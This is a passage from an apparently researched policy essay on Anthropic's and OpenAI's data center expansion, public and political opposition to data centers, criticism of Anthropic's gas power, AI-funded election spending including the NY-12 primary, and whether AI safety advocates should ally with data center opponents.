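Still, Anthropic probably cares about more than appearances. It moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier teams to safety projects, according to Rojas, and it has begun working with outside evaluators. OpenAI also gave up some secrecy by publishing its perplexity figures. Pachocki acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer view of the company's progress (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Both companies are now defending a lawsuit over their leaders' statements about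 slowing down.

Anthropic has accepted larger losses over a different principle. In February, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The refusal makes it easier to believe that Anthropic would sometimes put its principles ahead of revenue, but it doesn't show that the company would give up its place at the frontier, which it considers necessary for both its mission and its business.

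Reputation is therefore an incomplete explanation, but so far the restraint has been small compared with the expansion. Six weeks' rent on the first SpaceX lease is about $1.7 billion, and Anthropic can use those chips for other work during the delay. Its total spending commitments are more than 500 times that amount.

### Commitments that would help tell these readings apart

Commitments that require Anthropic or OpenAI to give something up, and that outsiders can check, would be better evidence than more essays, which won't settle whether either company would slow down.

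| Commitment | What it would show | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | The company is willing to let others check its promises | Anthropic has begun this voluntarily |
| A wait before new models help build their successors | The company will accept some delay alone | Anthropic has adopted 14 days |
| Contracts that let it cancel or suspend payments during a halt | It is keeping a slowdown affordable | None announced |
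| A fixed share of computing for safety research | New capacity will increase safety work | Anthropic has moved staff but announced no fixed share |
| Audited reports on how it uses its computing | Capacity for customers isn't going to capability research | Proposed by Larsen and Dean, with no announced adoption |
| Support for limits on large training sites | It would accept restraint even where that conflicts with its expansion | None announced, and both companies want faster construction |

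OpenAI's experience shows why a promised share of computing power needs an outside check. The company disbanded the team responsible for the work less than a year after pledging 20% in 2023.

Supporting limits on large training sites would be the most convincing of these commitments, because such limits would directly restrict what the companies are trying to build. But a company could have honest reasons to oppose them, since they might push training onto several smaller sites and could also block capacity meant for customers.

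An easier step would be for Anthropic, which is still signing leases, to ask for the right to suspend payments if a law or joint agreement required it to stop training. Landlords and lenders would charge more for that because they rely on steady rent. The extra cost would be a fair measure of how much Anthropic is willing to pay to keep the option of slowing down. Anthropic could publish the clause without revealing the rest of the contract.

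## How data center opponents judge safety-focused developers

Anthropic justifies its expansion partly by its safety work, but its data centers need as much power and cooling as those of a less careful developer. Its reputation for safety could still affect how data center opponents treat it. Some critics clearly hold it to a higher standard and resent its gas generators more than a rival's, but there is very little sign that opponents trust its promises more.

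### The size and makeup of the opposition

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI firm 10a Labs, tracks local disputes over data centers. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* (2026) reports that the project found the number of organized opposition groups had doubled to 833, across 49 states. In the first three months of 2026, opponents delayed or blocked at least 75 projects worth $130 billion. Teirstein and Yoder report that the groups are fighting about 1,500 planned data centers, so the number delayed or blocked in those three months equals about 5% of that total.

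Counts of local restrictions differ widely. *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (NationofChange, 2026) reports that more than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centers by August. *As Anthropic's IPO Looms, The Company Faces A Significant Risk* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that at least 76 localities had attempted a halt or a ban. The larger count probably includes milder limits, such as zoning rules.

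Data center opponents come from both the left and the right. In Box Elder County, Utah, where nearly 80% of voters chose Trump in 2024, conservatives are fighting a 40,000-acre project over its tax breaks and its effect on the shrinking Great Salt Lake. In June, voters in left-leaning Monterey Park, California, permanently banned data centers. Teirstein and Yoder cite a survey in which 53% of conservative Republicans opposed a local data center, compared with 44% of moderate Republicans.

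Politicians have followed with efforts to restrict data centers. Texas and New York had both paused permits for large data centers by the summer, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Texas, led by Governor Greg Abbott, had long welcomed developers before the pause. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who had courted data center investment, signed an order in August setting strict standards for new projects, as 杨 reported. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are behind the bill to pause AI data center construction nationwide.

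On November 3, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The results are lopsided partly because towns rarely vote on data centers unless they are already fighting over one. Unlike a poll, though, many of the measures restrict construction.

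### What people told pollsters

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a survey from March 2 to 18, 2026, that asked whether people would favor or oppose building AI data centers in their area. Of all respondents, 71% were opposed and 48% were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant.

Heatmap Pro, the research service of the energy news site Heatmap, has asked a similar question several times. *The Backlash to the Boom* (Meyer, 2026) reports that Americans were evenly split in August 2025, but about 70% were opposed by late May 2026. Thubron, in *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes*, lists rising electricity costs among the main reasons. By August 2026, opposition had reached 75%.

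| Poll | Dates in 2026 | People asked | Opposed to one nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | US adults | 71% |
| Heatmap Pro | Late May | A few thousand Americans | About 70% |
| Annenberg | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% |
| Heatmap Pro | August 8–13 | 2,045 registered voters | 75% |

Annenberg's figure is lower mostly because its survey let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and 25% did. Another 14% were in favor. Among those who took a side, 81% were opposed, a higher share than in Gallup's poll.

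One survey found milder public opposition. Harvard's Salata Institute scored responses from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), and data centers got 0.51, compared with 0.37 for petrochemical plants and 0.61 for large e-commerce warehouses. Still, 66% of respondents expected a data center to raise electricity prices.

Few of the people polled about data centers have lived near one. Fortune (2026) cites a survey in which 23% thought there might be one near their home, including 8% who knew for sure. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that living near one made little difference to people's views in an April Pew Research Center poll. Most opponents must therefore be relying on the news, their neighbors or what they already think of the industry, so a company's reputation could affect their views.

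### Whether people object to the buildings or to AI

In April, Gallup asked opponents to explain in their own words why they were opposed. Half mentioned the resources that data centers use, with 18% naming water and 18% naming energy. About a fifth mentioned traffic, land use and other local effects, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills. Only 14% gave a negative view of AI itself, according to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*. If the same proportion holds for the 71% in the March survey, about one American adult in ten opposes a local data center mainly because of AI.

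People mention AI more often when a pollster mentions it first. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* asked people to check everything on a list that they would think about if a company proposed a data center in their community. Higher energy or water prices came first, at 58.8%, and environmental harm second, at 50.4%. But 43.7% checked job losses from AI or automation.

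Some researchers think dislike of AI drives more of the opposition than these answers suggest. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute ran a randomized experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities, but that their opinion of a data center is a judgment on the whole AI industry.

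The polling firm Public First reached a similar view after surveying 2,007 adults from August 8 to 12 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors building data centers. The firm's head of research attributed the growth in opposition partly to "growing concern about AI in general" (ITIF, 2026), but his own data are less clear. When respondents had to choose, they focused on resources and costs, and water use mattered most in which kind of data center they would accept (Public First, 2026).

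Annenberg's survey is the best evidence that the objections are mainly local. Heavy AI users were much less likely than people who hadn't used AI in the past month to expect it to affect the country badly (29% compared with 54%), but they were almost as likely to oppose a data center nearby (60% compared with 64%). If opposition depended mainly on people's views of AI, the second gap should be much larger. Opposition also rose 12 points in about four months, while opinions of AI and of regulating it barely changed.

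The two sets of findings are compatible. People who distrust AI companies may be quicker to believe the worst about a proposed data center, even if they fear a higher bill or a dry well. But a safety record directly addresses only a small part of opponents' concerns. Strict testing for biological weapons risks doesn't address worries about water, and someone worried about losing a job to AI may see a more capable and reliable model as a bigger threat.

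### Whether promises change minds

Several surveys suggest that companies could win people over with better terms. The American Infrastructure Alliance, an industry group, found that 67% of Ohio respondents viewed data centers unfavorably, but that more viewed them favorably than unfavorably once it described promises on bills, jobs and taxes. When the Rainey Center tested similar messages, 42% of voters became more supportive after hearing about grid upgrades, for a net gain of 33 points. The White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge produced a net gain of 22 points.

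Arguments about taxes, jobs and fighting inflation also scored higher than the argument about competition with China, which Anthropic relied on when it asked the government for faster construction in 2025. The China argument may have persuaded officials, but the others are better suited to a zoning hearing.

Voters' support also depends on the type of power plant. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a June survey for the advocacy group Climate Power, found voters receptive to data centers that run on wind and solar. Climate Power (2026) reports that net support was 60 points higher for clean energy than for coal. Coal's net support was -21 points, so clean energy's must be about +39. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy and had as much interest in that result as the Ohio sponsor had in its own.

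All these polls are limited because people hear a promise from an interviewer and nobody argues back. In a real dispute, a neighbor will point out that the promise is voluntary. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the companies that signed the White House pledge all made their promises on electricity bills between January and early March 2026. Annenberg's measure of opposition then rose from 49% to 61% by the summer. The promises clearly didn't stop opposition from rising, though it might have risen more without them.

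### Climate Power's case against Anthropic

In *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk*, published on November 9, 2026, Climate Power president Lori Lodes wrote that Anthropic "cannot claim to be the responsible alternative while following Musk's polluting playbook". She also cited the company's "public benefit corporation" label and said there was no public benefit in asking communities to accept dirty air in exchange for more computing power.

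The comparison with Musk comes from Climate Power's Data Center Air Pollution Tracker, which scores eight companies from 0 to 100. The score gives equal weight to how many of a company's data center projects use, or plan to use, on-site gas plants and how much carbon dioxide the local grids emit per megawatt-hour. According to the sustainability news outlet Trellis, the scale treats 200 pounds as the cleanest grid and 1,000 pounds as the dirtiest. The project data come from the research firm Cleanview, and the tracker changes daily.

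A score like this doesn't measure how much pollution a company causes. Suppose one company has two projects, both with on-site gas, that together generate 0.2 GW from it. Another has 20 projects, and the five with on-site gas generate 2 GW from it. The first company does worse on the share of projects that use gas, but the second burns ten times as much. Neither factor directly measures soot or nitrogen oxides, which harm the neighbors' lungs.

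The tracker also counts planned sites. Lodes wrote that Anthropic "is outpolluting Elon Musk's operation", but some of the plants that lower a company's score may not be running yet, and some may never open. Anthropic also rents computing at Musk's Colossus campus in Memphis, so part of the pollution from Musk's operation comes from running Claude. If the tracker assigns all of Colossus to Musk, it makes Anthropic look cleaner than it is and Musk's business dirtier.

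Climate Power has better evidence for its claim about the direction Anthropic has taken. Lodes acknowledged that Anthropic was "one of the cleaner companies" when the tracking began. In late July it still scored slightly better than OpenAI and far better than Musk's xAI. Thomas (2026) then reported in Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that between June and October Anthropic had gone from an insignificant buyer of on-site gas power to one of the largest. Since the tracker uses Cleanview's data, that change probably explains most of the fall in Anthropic's score.

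Climate Power accepts that companies will build data centers but wants them to be cleaner. It asked Anthropic to put its billions into clean power and protections for nearby communities. A company that wanted to be the responsible alternative could do this and keep growing, at least where clean power is available in time.

### Joshi's case against the whole industry

Ketan Joshi, a climate writer who used to work in the wind industry, wrote in a May 2026 post on the Colossus deal that Anthropic "isn't the 'good one'" and just pays more attention to public relations. He aimed the post at Anthropic's admirers as much as at the company. After a dispute over military uses of AI, a campaign called QuitGPT had urged people to leave OpenAI's ChatGPT and pay for Claude instead. Joshi thought the campaign had sent well-meaning people to a company whose servers would now run in a facility notorious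 for polluting a Black community.

Two of the specific complaints are easy to check. Anthropic publishes no formal account of its energy use and emissions, although Google, Microsoft and Meta do. Its purchase of gas generators in 2026 didn't break an earlier commitment to clean power. *Build AI in America*, the company's 2025 report, had already shown that it was willing to burn gas by suggesting that the government set targets for new natural gas projects.

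Joshi also argues that Colossus is typical of the industry. On a list of 1,358 planned and operating projects, 184 would emit more greenhouse gas than Colossus. This supports the claim that other companies are building worse sites, but it also puts Colossus among the most polluting 14% of the list, and many of the 184 may never open, while Colossus already exists.

Joshi's argument is strong because it explains why having a different company use the data centers wouldn't help. Joshi blames the size of the new projects and the hurry to build them, rather than anything inherently dirty about data centers. By that standard, a safety-focused developer is no better than its rivals if it needs just as much power just as soon. *State of AI Climate Impact 2026* (Joshi, 2026) applied the same criticism to the whole AI industry in November, but Joshi also published a separate extract on Anthropic.

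### How Anthropic has answered

Anthropic has said little in its own defense. According to Joshi, the company responded to journalists' questions about its energy use by pointing them to a blog post, which Joshi considers a misleading attempt to play down technology companies' climate impact. Anthropic also says it is working to broaden its energy mix, but Better Data Center Project found no direct US renewable energy commitments from the company.

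Anthropic's most detailed answer to communities is its promise on electricity bills, which includes paying for substations. That promise doesn't address the complaint from Climate Power and Joshi, or answer Lodes's question about what the company would do to protect families' health. A family living beside a gas plant could have its whole bill increase refunded and still breathe the exhaust.

Anthropic could reasonably argue that clean power wasn't ready in time, a risk it had warned investors about, and that a delay would have left frontier AI development to less careful companies. But people in Memphis would then have to accept dirtier air so that Anthropic can influence its competitors, and they would have to take the benefit on trust.

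### What neighbors could know about the tenant

A company's safety reputation can only affect a local dispute if people know the company is involved, and often they don't. Anthropic rents nearly all of its computing, so somebody else usually finds the land, applies for the permits and deals with the neighbors. Anthropic may also sign its lease after the local decision. Better Data Center Project could not connect more than a third of Anthropic's contracted capacity to any known site.

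Opponents also object to secrecy. Developers ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, which can prevent the officials from naming the company behind a project. Common Dreams quotes an industry critic who lists these agreements among the reasons for public distrust.

Anthropic named Texas and New York when it announced its Fluidstack project, but not the exact sites, so residents couldn't tell from the announcement whether a local project was for Anthropic. Its later promise on electricity bills should cover the sites, since it is developing them with a partner, but that promise is national and doesn't identify specific towns. Annenberg says these are also the two states that have paused permits for large data centers, and a pause based on size applies to safety-focused tenants as much as to any others.

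People in Memphis do know the companies, but the fight there began before Anthropic arrived. Climate Power notes that within 11 months xAI's data center became one of the county's largest sources of smog-forming pollution, in a mostly Black neighborhood in an area with the state's highest rate of emergency visits for asthma. According to a report that Joshi quotes, Musk also pledged to build a water recycling plant to spare the city's groundwater, but work on it has stopped. Anthropic became a customer in May 2026. It could have made the recycling plant a condition of renting the chips, but the reported terms cover only price and length. Anthropic's promise on electricity bills doesn't directly apply because the company is leasing an existing site.

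Epoch AI lists the data center campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, under both Anthropic and Amazon, and ranks it as the largest known AI data center by the power its computers can draw. Anyone who looks it up can identify Anthropic as the tenant. But Amazon, the cloud company, supplies the computing, so complaints about noise or construction would naturally go to Amazon first.

Saline Township, Michigan, is the clearest case of a community facing a developer with a safety mission. Officials there rejected a data center backed by OpenAI before a lawsuit forced a settlement. They may have voted without considering OpenAI's founding promises about safe AI, since a zoning board normally has no reason to ask how a tenant tests its models.

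### What Anthropic told investors about the opposition

Anthropic doesn't expect its reputation to protect it from data center opponents. According to Tiarsmith, who relays an account based on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, the company's prospectus warns that growing organized opposition to data center construction could target projects linked to Anthropic. The prospectus also warns that delays in getting energy, water and other services for the company's dedicated data centers could slow the arrival of new computing capacity.

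The warning is one of many in the filing. Nolan counted about 94 pages of risks out of roughly 300. But in meetings before the share sale, investors repeatedly asked Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, what would happen if data center construction slowed, according to Yang.

Anthropic was more open than SpaceX with investors about the risk of public anger over pollution. SpaceX owns the Memphis site where Anthropic rents computing. Gizmodo found that SpaceX's prospectus, from earlier in 2026, mentioned the company's reliance on natural gas in a passage about regulation but not in any section about public anger. However, public hostility to data centers had grown between that prospectus and Anthropic's filing.

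Tiarsmith quotes Michael Pearce, an economist at Oxford Economics, who considers local officials a more immediate threat to data center construction than the federal government. This is a risk for Anthropic because it mostly can't cancel its cloud agreements, so it could be stuck with commitments to suppliers who are struggling to get permits.

### Whether a safety reputation helps or hurts

Most opponents seem to treat safety-focused developers like any other technology company. Food & Water Action's *The People Have Spoken* (2026) attacks "Big Tech" as a whole. Alex Beauchamp of its sister organization, Food & Water Watch, told Teirstein and Yoder that the industry's chief executives are "real, actual villains to a lot of people". Their article names OpenAI's Sam Altman, alongside Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, among the executives familiar to the public. It also cites a survey in which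 only 7% of voters trusted technology chief executives to make decisions that affect their lives.

National critics single out Anthropic, and its reputation makes their criticism harsher. Lodes and Joshi both begin by saying that people consider Anthropic the responsible company, then cite its gas contracts to argue that it isn't. OpenAI scored slightly worse than Anthropic in July, but a complaint about broken expectations is more effective against the company that people expect more from. Climate Power earlier considered Anthropic one of the cleaner companies because of its power supply, not its AI safety work.

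QuitGPT is the best evidence that some people reward Anthropic for its principles. But its supporters were choosing a chatbot, which takes little effort, and reacting to military contracts. Annenberg found that heavy AI users are about as opposed to a data center nearby as people who never use AI, which suggests that this goodwill would have little effect in a zoning dispute.

The evidence on how opponents judge safety-focused developers is fairly weak. There is strong evidence on how many people oppose data centers and reasonably good evidence on why, but the main polls asked about a data center without naming a company. The criticism of Anthropic comes mostly from national climate campaigners, whose priorities may differ from those of a resident worried about noise. At the sites, it is hard to tell whether opponents are indifferent to Anthropic's safety record or simply don't know that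 Anthropic is the tenant.

An inexpensive survey experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could describe the same data center to several groups of people, with the same power plant and promises about electricity bills, and change only the description of the tenant. One group would read that it was for Anthropic, with a sentence about the company's safety work, and the others that it was for OpenAI, xAI or an unnamed company. If the first group were no more willing to accept the project, Anthropic's reputation would not be helping it win local support. A second version could add the gas generators, to test whether people object to them more when the company calls itself responsible.

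## What the companies' position means for independent safety advocates

Anthropic's reputation for safety may not help it much at a zoning hearing, but its pursuit of electricity can still cause trouble for independent safety advocates. Although they didn't ask for 50 GW or order gas generators, a resident fighting a data center could reasonably wonder which side they are on. They use many of Anthropic's arguments and support some of the same laws, and in 2026 some of them backed a candidate for Congress who also had help from an Anthropic-funded group.

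### How advocates are connected to the companies

The most visible connection between the companies and independent safety advocates is a shared vocabulary. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires developers of frontier models to write safety plans and report safety incidents to the government. Dollars & Sense's *The AI Safety War in My Back Yard* calls the bill "essentially a version of the safety proposals of AI giant, Anthropic". The article's author had just hosted a fundraiser for a candidate running against the bill's sponsor. The description also omits that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, complained in June 2025 that the bill was too broad.

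Many advocates held these views before Anthropic was founded in 2021. Masley began worrying about AI in 2016. He belongs to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and was pained to hear a panelist ask whether the movement was "just hopping on the AI bandwagon".

Some funders support both Anthropic and its potential critics. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz took part. Both are also major donors to AI safety groups. An advocate who depends on such a donor has some reason to soften criticism of the company. But the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped found, published an open letter in March 2023 asking every AI laboratory, including Anthropic, to stop training its most powerful systems for six months.

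People also move between the companies and the groups that watch them. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI with Anthropic's founders, then started the Alignment Research Center, where the evaluator METR began. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. But former colleagues can be harsh critics. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly, and then founded the AI Futures Project. His colleague there, Eli Lifland, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, which Anthropic opposes.

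Of advocates' connections to these companies, joint support for legislation helps them most. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version of California's first major AI safety bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, and endorsed later bills. A legislator who hears from a frontier developer that a rule is workable may take the advocates more seriously, but may also suspect that Anthropic wrote the rule to suit itself.

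None of these connections shows that advocates support Anthropic's plans for power. They do make it easy for an opponent to assume so.

### Who pays for political campaigns about AI

Companies fund groups in two separate debates, one over how strictly governments should regulate AI models and the other over whether communities should accept data centers. Some of these groups are super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Others are nonprofits that can keep their donors secret.

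| Group | Reported backers | What it campaigns for | Reported money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | Anthropic | AI safety rules, and candidates who support them | $20 million from Anthropic |
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others | Lighter, national AI rules, and candidates who support them | $75.1 million raised by September 2026 |
| Build American AI | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Brockman and his wife | National AI rules and data centers | $50 million in reserve |
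| American Infrastructure Alliance | OpenAI, Blackstone, SoftBank and building trades unions | Data centers | Not reported |

Public First Action (no relation to the polling firm Public First) is the main group that Anthropic funds. The company donated $20 million to it (Bellan, 2026, *Anthropic-funded group backs candidate attacked by rival AI super PAC*). In July the group started a $15 million project to win conservative support for AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia (2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

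Leading the Future wants a single national framework in place of state laws. *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) cites regulatory filings that put the group's funds at $75.1 million. Several news reports give a figure above $100 million, perhaps because they include pledges. Brockman donates as an individual, so calling his contributions OpenAI's money is a little imprecise, whereas Anthropic donated to Public First Action as a company.

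On August 31, Build American AI, an ally of Leading the Future, announced a campaign for data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) notes that OpenAI plans large data centers in Ohio and Wisconsin. The country's largest data center trade association has been running its own advertising groups in eight states since 2024.

OpenAI became directly involved in late September, when the American Infrastructure Alliance launched. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) describes a group that wants to work with governments on data center standards, while *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (Cawley, 2026) says its first job is to stop states from blocking data centers. Building trades unions get work from construction, but Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response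 To Data Centers* reports that the alliance has exposed disagreement within the labor movement.

Public First Action's reported campaigns are about AI safeguards, and no Anthropic-funded group is known to have campaigned for or against data centers. Political nonprofits disclose little, so one could have done so without the public knowing. Anthropic has little need to pay for a campaign supporting data centers, because if Build American AI persuades an Ohio town to accept one, Anthropic can rent space in it as easily as OpenAI can.

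Safety advocates and data center opponents do share an adversary, because the network behind Build American AI wants to override state safety laws and is also paying to defend data centers. In its advertisements, Build American AI uses the same letter to ask Congress for grid investment and "a unified approach" to AI, and it warns in one ad that innovation "grinds to a halt" when rules differ between states. Anthropic opposes overriding state safety laws but has proposed using federal land to get around county zoning.

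### The New York primary

The June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, was the clearest test of how company money affects a safety advocate. Alex Bores, a state legislator with a computer science degree, had sponsored the RAISE Act. His main opponent was Micah Lasher, another state legislator.

| | Alex Bores | Micah Lasher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted independent tests of powerful models | Co-sponsored the RAISE Act |
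| Data centers | Faster permits for developers that use mostly renewable power and pay extra to improve the grid | A moratorium |
| Spending by AI groups | $19.26 million for him, $8.15 million against him | No major spending for him |
| Share of the vote | 35% | 39.1% |

The vote shares and spending totals come from AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports Lasher's support for a moratorium.

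Bores accepted a case for taking AI risk seriously that most advocates would recognize. In *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026), he told the New York Editorial Board that a 10% chance of human extinction seemed a reasonable estimate, and that at such odds "the federal government should be thinking about it and acting on it". He saw data centers partly as an opportunity, because New York has struggled for decades to pay for a better grid and the industry had almost unlimited money and was "really willing to pay for speed". Developers that met his conditions would move to the front of the line for permits and grid connections, pushing dirtier projects back.

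This is closer to Anthropic's position than a moratorium is, but it comes with a clean power condition that Anthropic didn't want.

Leading the Future attacked Bores first. By February it had spent $1.1 million against him, and Public First Action's Democratic arm had responded with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By late June, pro-safety groups had spent nearly $28 million on elections nationwide, about 70% of it on this race. Outside groups of all kinds had spent more than $6.3 million for Bores by the time of a televised debate in June, so at least $13 million of the pro-safety money came after the debate.

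Not all of the $19.26 million can be attributed to Anthropic. An early count in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists three pro-safety super PACs supporting Bores, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, funded one of the groups behind him. The tracker also shows that employees don't always agree with their bosses. Anthropic's staff gave Bores $186,000, and OpenAI's staff gave him $57,500 while their company's president was funding advertisements against him.

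Some of Bores's support had nothing to do with company money. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urged readers to help him because of his work on AI safety. Our Revolution's *Alex Bores for Congress in NY-12* also endorsed him for the RAISE Act. Our Revolution has links to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to halt data center construction, but it supported Bores despite his offer of faster permits.

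Bores's opponents focused on the money behind him, presenting the sponsor of the state's AI safety law as the industry's candidate. In the debate, Lasher called himself the only candidate "who is not backed by any of the big AI companies", according to City & State's *AI and crypto take center stage at NY-12 debate* (2026). Jack Schlossberg, who finished third, asked whether regulators would be "in the pocket of the AI industry". Bores answered that OpenAI would be thrilled if any of his opponents won.

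It is hard to say how much this hurt Bores. Lasher was already the favorite, had the retiring congressman's endorsement and benefited from $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which works for AI safety rules, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him. The spending against Bores may have made him a serious candidate, and the spending in his favor then gave his opponents something to attack. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, called the result a "tactical defeat", The Information reported.

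The result was much better for AI safety policy than for Bores, because Lasher had supported the same law and, Rogelberg reports, promised to pursue the same AI agenda. In his victory speech, Lasher told both companies he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". A safety advocate could have got most of what they wanted from either candidate, and with Lasher they wouldn't have had to explain Anthropic's money.

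Anthropic's electricity use wasn't part of the attack in the debate, and Manhattan is an unlikely place for a gigawatt data center. In a district with a contested data center site, an opponent could make a harsher attack by telling voters that the company helping the candidate also wants to keep their county from voting on the project.

### Masley's case against counting on the backlash

Masley thinks the data center backlash is neutral or somewhat harmful for AI safety, though he says he could be badly wrong. He cites polls in which few data center opponents mention the risks that worry safety advocates, and concludes that the opponents are potential allies but their movement won't turn into a demand for AI safety by itself.

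Masley also doubts that local bans slow AI down. All the data center buildings in use in 2028 will fit in an area the size of Disney World, so developers have plenty of other places to build. When one county rejects a project, others usually compete for it. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state delays AI progress by five to ten hours, even if the blocked projects don't move elsewhere.

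One state's ban can do little to delay progress. If the delays simply add up, fifty such bans would delay it by about three weeks at most. A nationwide halt would probably delay it longer, because developers can absorb the loss of a few sites much more easily than the loss of all of them.

Frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, and Masley knows of no local campaign that has blocked one. He thinks restrictions mostly affect inference, making AI slower and more expensive for ordinary people while the models keep improving and the public sees less of what they can do.

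This part of his case is weaker than it was a few years ago. Inference now helps to build new models, and sales to customers pay for training. A serious shortage of computing for inference would slow both. The shortage would have to be national, though, and local bans haven't come close to causing one.

Masley's most original worry is that campaigns against data centers could make it harder to pass rules for AI models. He suspects voters would consider a candidate who wants to ban data centers tougher on AI than one who wants strict rules for models. A politician who supports a moratorium has then done "something about AI", and a later proposal for model rules may seem unnecessary. Voters also have limited attention for AI, which ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues in a survey Rogelberg cites.

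New York offers some evidence for this. In May 2026, Hochul ruled out a "flat-out moratorium". By July, she had announced a one-year pause on large data centers and made it a centerpiece of her reelection campaign, according to *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (Campbell, 2026). Bores said her office had "significantly" watered down the RAISE Act before she signed it. She could therefore campaign as tough on AI after weakening the state's rules for AI models.

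The order of events gives Masley's argument less support. Hochul signed the safety law seven months before she announced the pause, so the pause can't have replaced it. The pause also didn't satisfy legislators, who had already passed their own bill on June 4. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the bill had not yet reached Hochul in early December. A better test would be whether people who try to strengthen the RAISE Act are told that New York has already dealt with AI.

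In Utah, Karianne Lisonbee made opposition to a proposed data center central to her primary campaign against Representative Blake Moore, who didn't directly oppose it, and she lost. Doug Fiefia, whom the White House had pressured to drop an AI transparency bill, won his state Senate race the same day.

Masley also objects that false claims about AI's water and electricity use encourage people to think AI is wasteful and useless, which makes it harder for them to believe it could be powerful and dangerous. He adds that pressure to scatter the computers among smaller buildings could make frontier training harder to monitor, because a few giant campuses are easy to find and watch.

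As an exception, he thinks a national moratorium might be good policy if it came with strict export controls to keep China from catching up. He also wants advocates to talk with opponents as "intelligent friends", which includes telling them when they have a fact wrong.

Most of Masley's argument would hold even if Anthropic had never asked for more power. The exception is his worry about which position looks tough on the industry. He notes that people increasingly see rules on AI models as friendly to technology companies, and Anthropic makes that easier to believe by supporting such rules and funding candidates who want them while building data centers.

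### The case for an alliance

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have made the most direct attempt to join the two causes. Their bill would stop the construction and expansion of data centers until Congress passes a comprehensive law on AI's economic, environmental and safety effects, according to the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Even if the pause did little to slow AI, it would give companies a reason to want a law. Companies that would rather have no new rules now benefit when Congress is slow, but under the bill they would lose construction time with every month of delay.

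The bill covers the whole country, which answers Masley's objection that projects simply move to another county, though they could still move abroad. The other danger is that companies would lobby for the weakest law Congress could call comprehensive, and opponents who mainly care about electricity bills might accept it. Safety advocates would need to agree on the safety terms with their allies before the pause began, while they still had some influence over when it ended.

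Lasher's campaign suggests that a politician can support both causes without much difficulty. *Sanders-backed progressives try to make AI the new AIPAC* (Weigel, 2026) describes left-leaning candidates around the country campaigning against the AI industry's influence. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, gives local governments model policies for limiting data centers. It focuses mainly on the harm the industry does now, so it would be more an ally of safety advocates than a safety advocate itself.

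The case for this alliance depends on how badly Anthropic needs new data centers, whether or not the company is sincere about safety. A company that didn't need them would have no reason to bargain. Anthropic has made itself easier to pressure by contracting for 15 GW, most of it not yet running.

### Schneier's view that data centers are only a starting point

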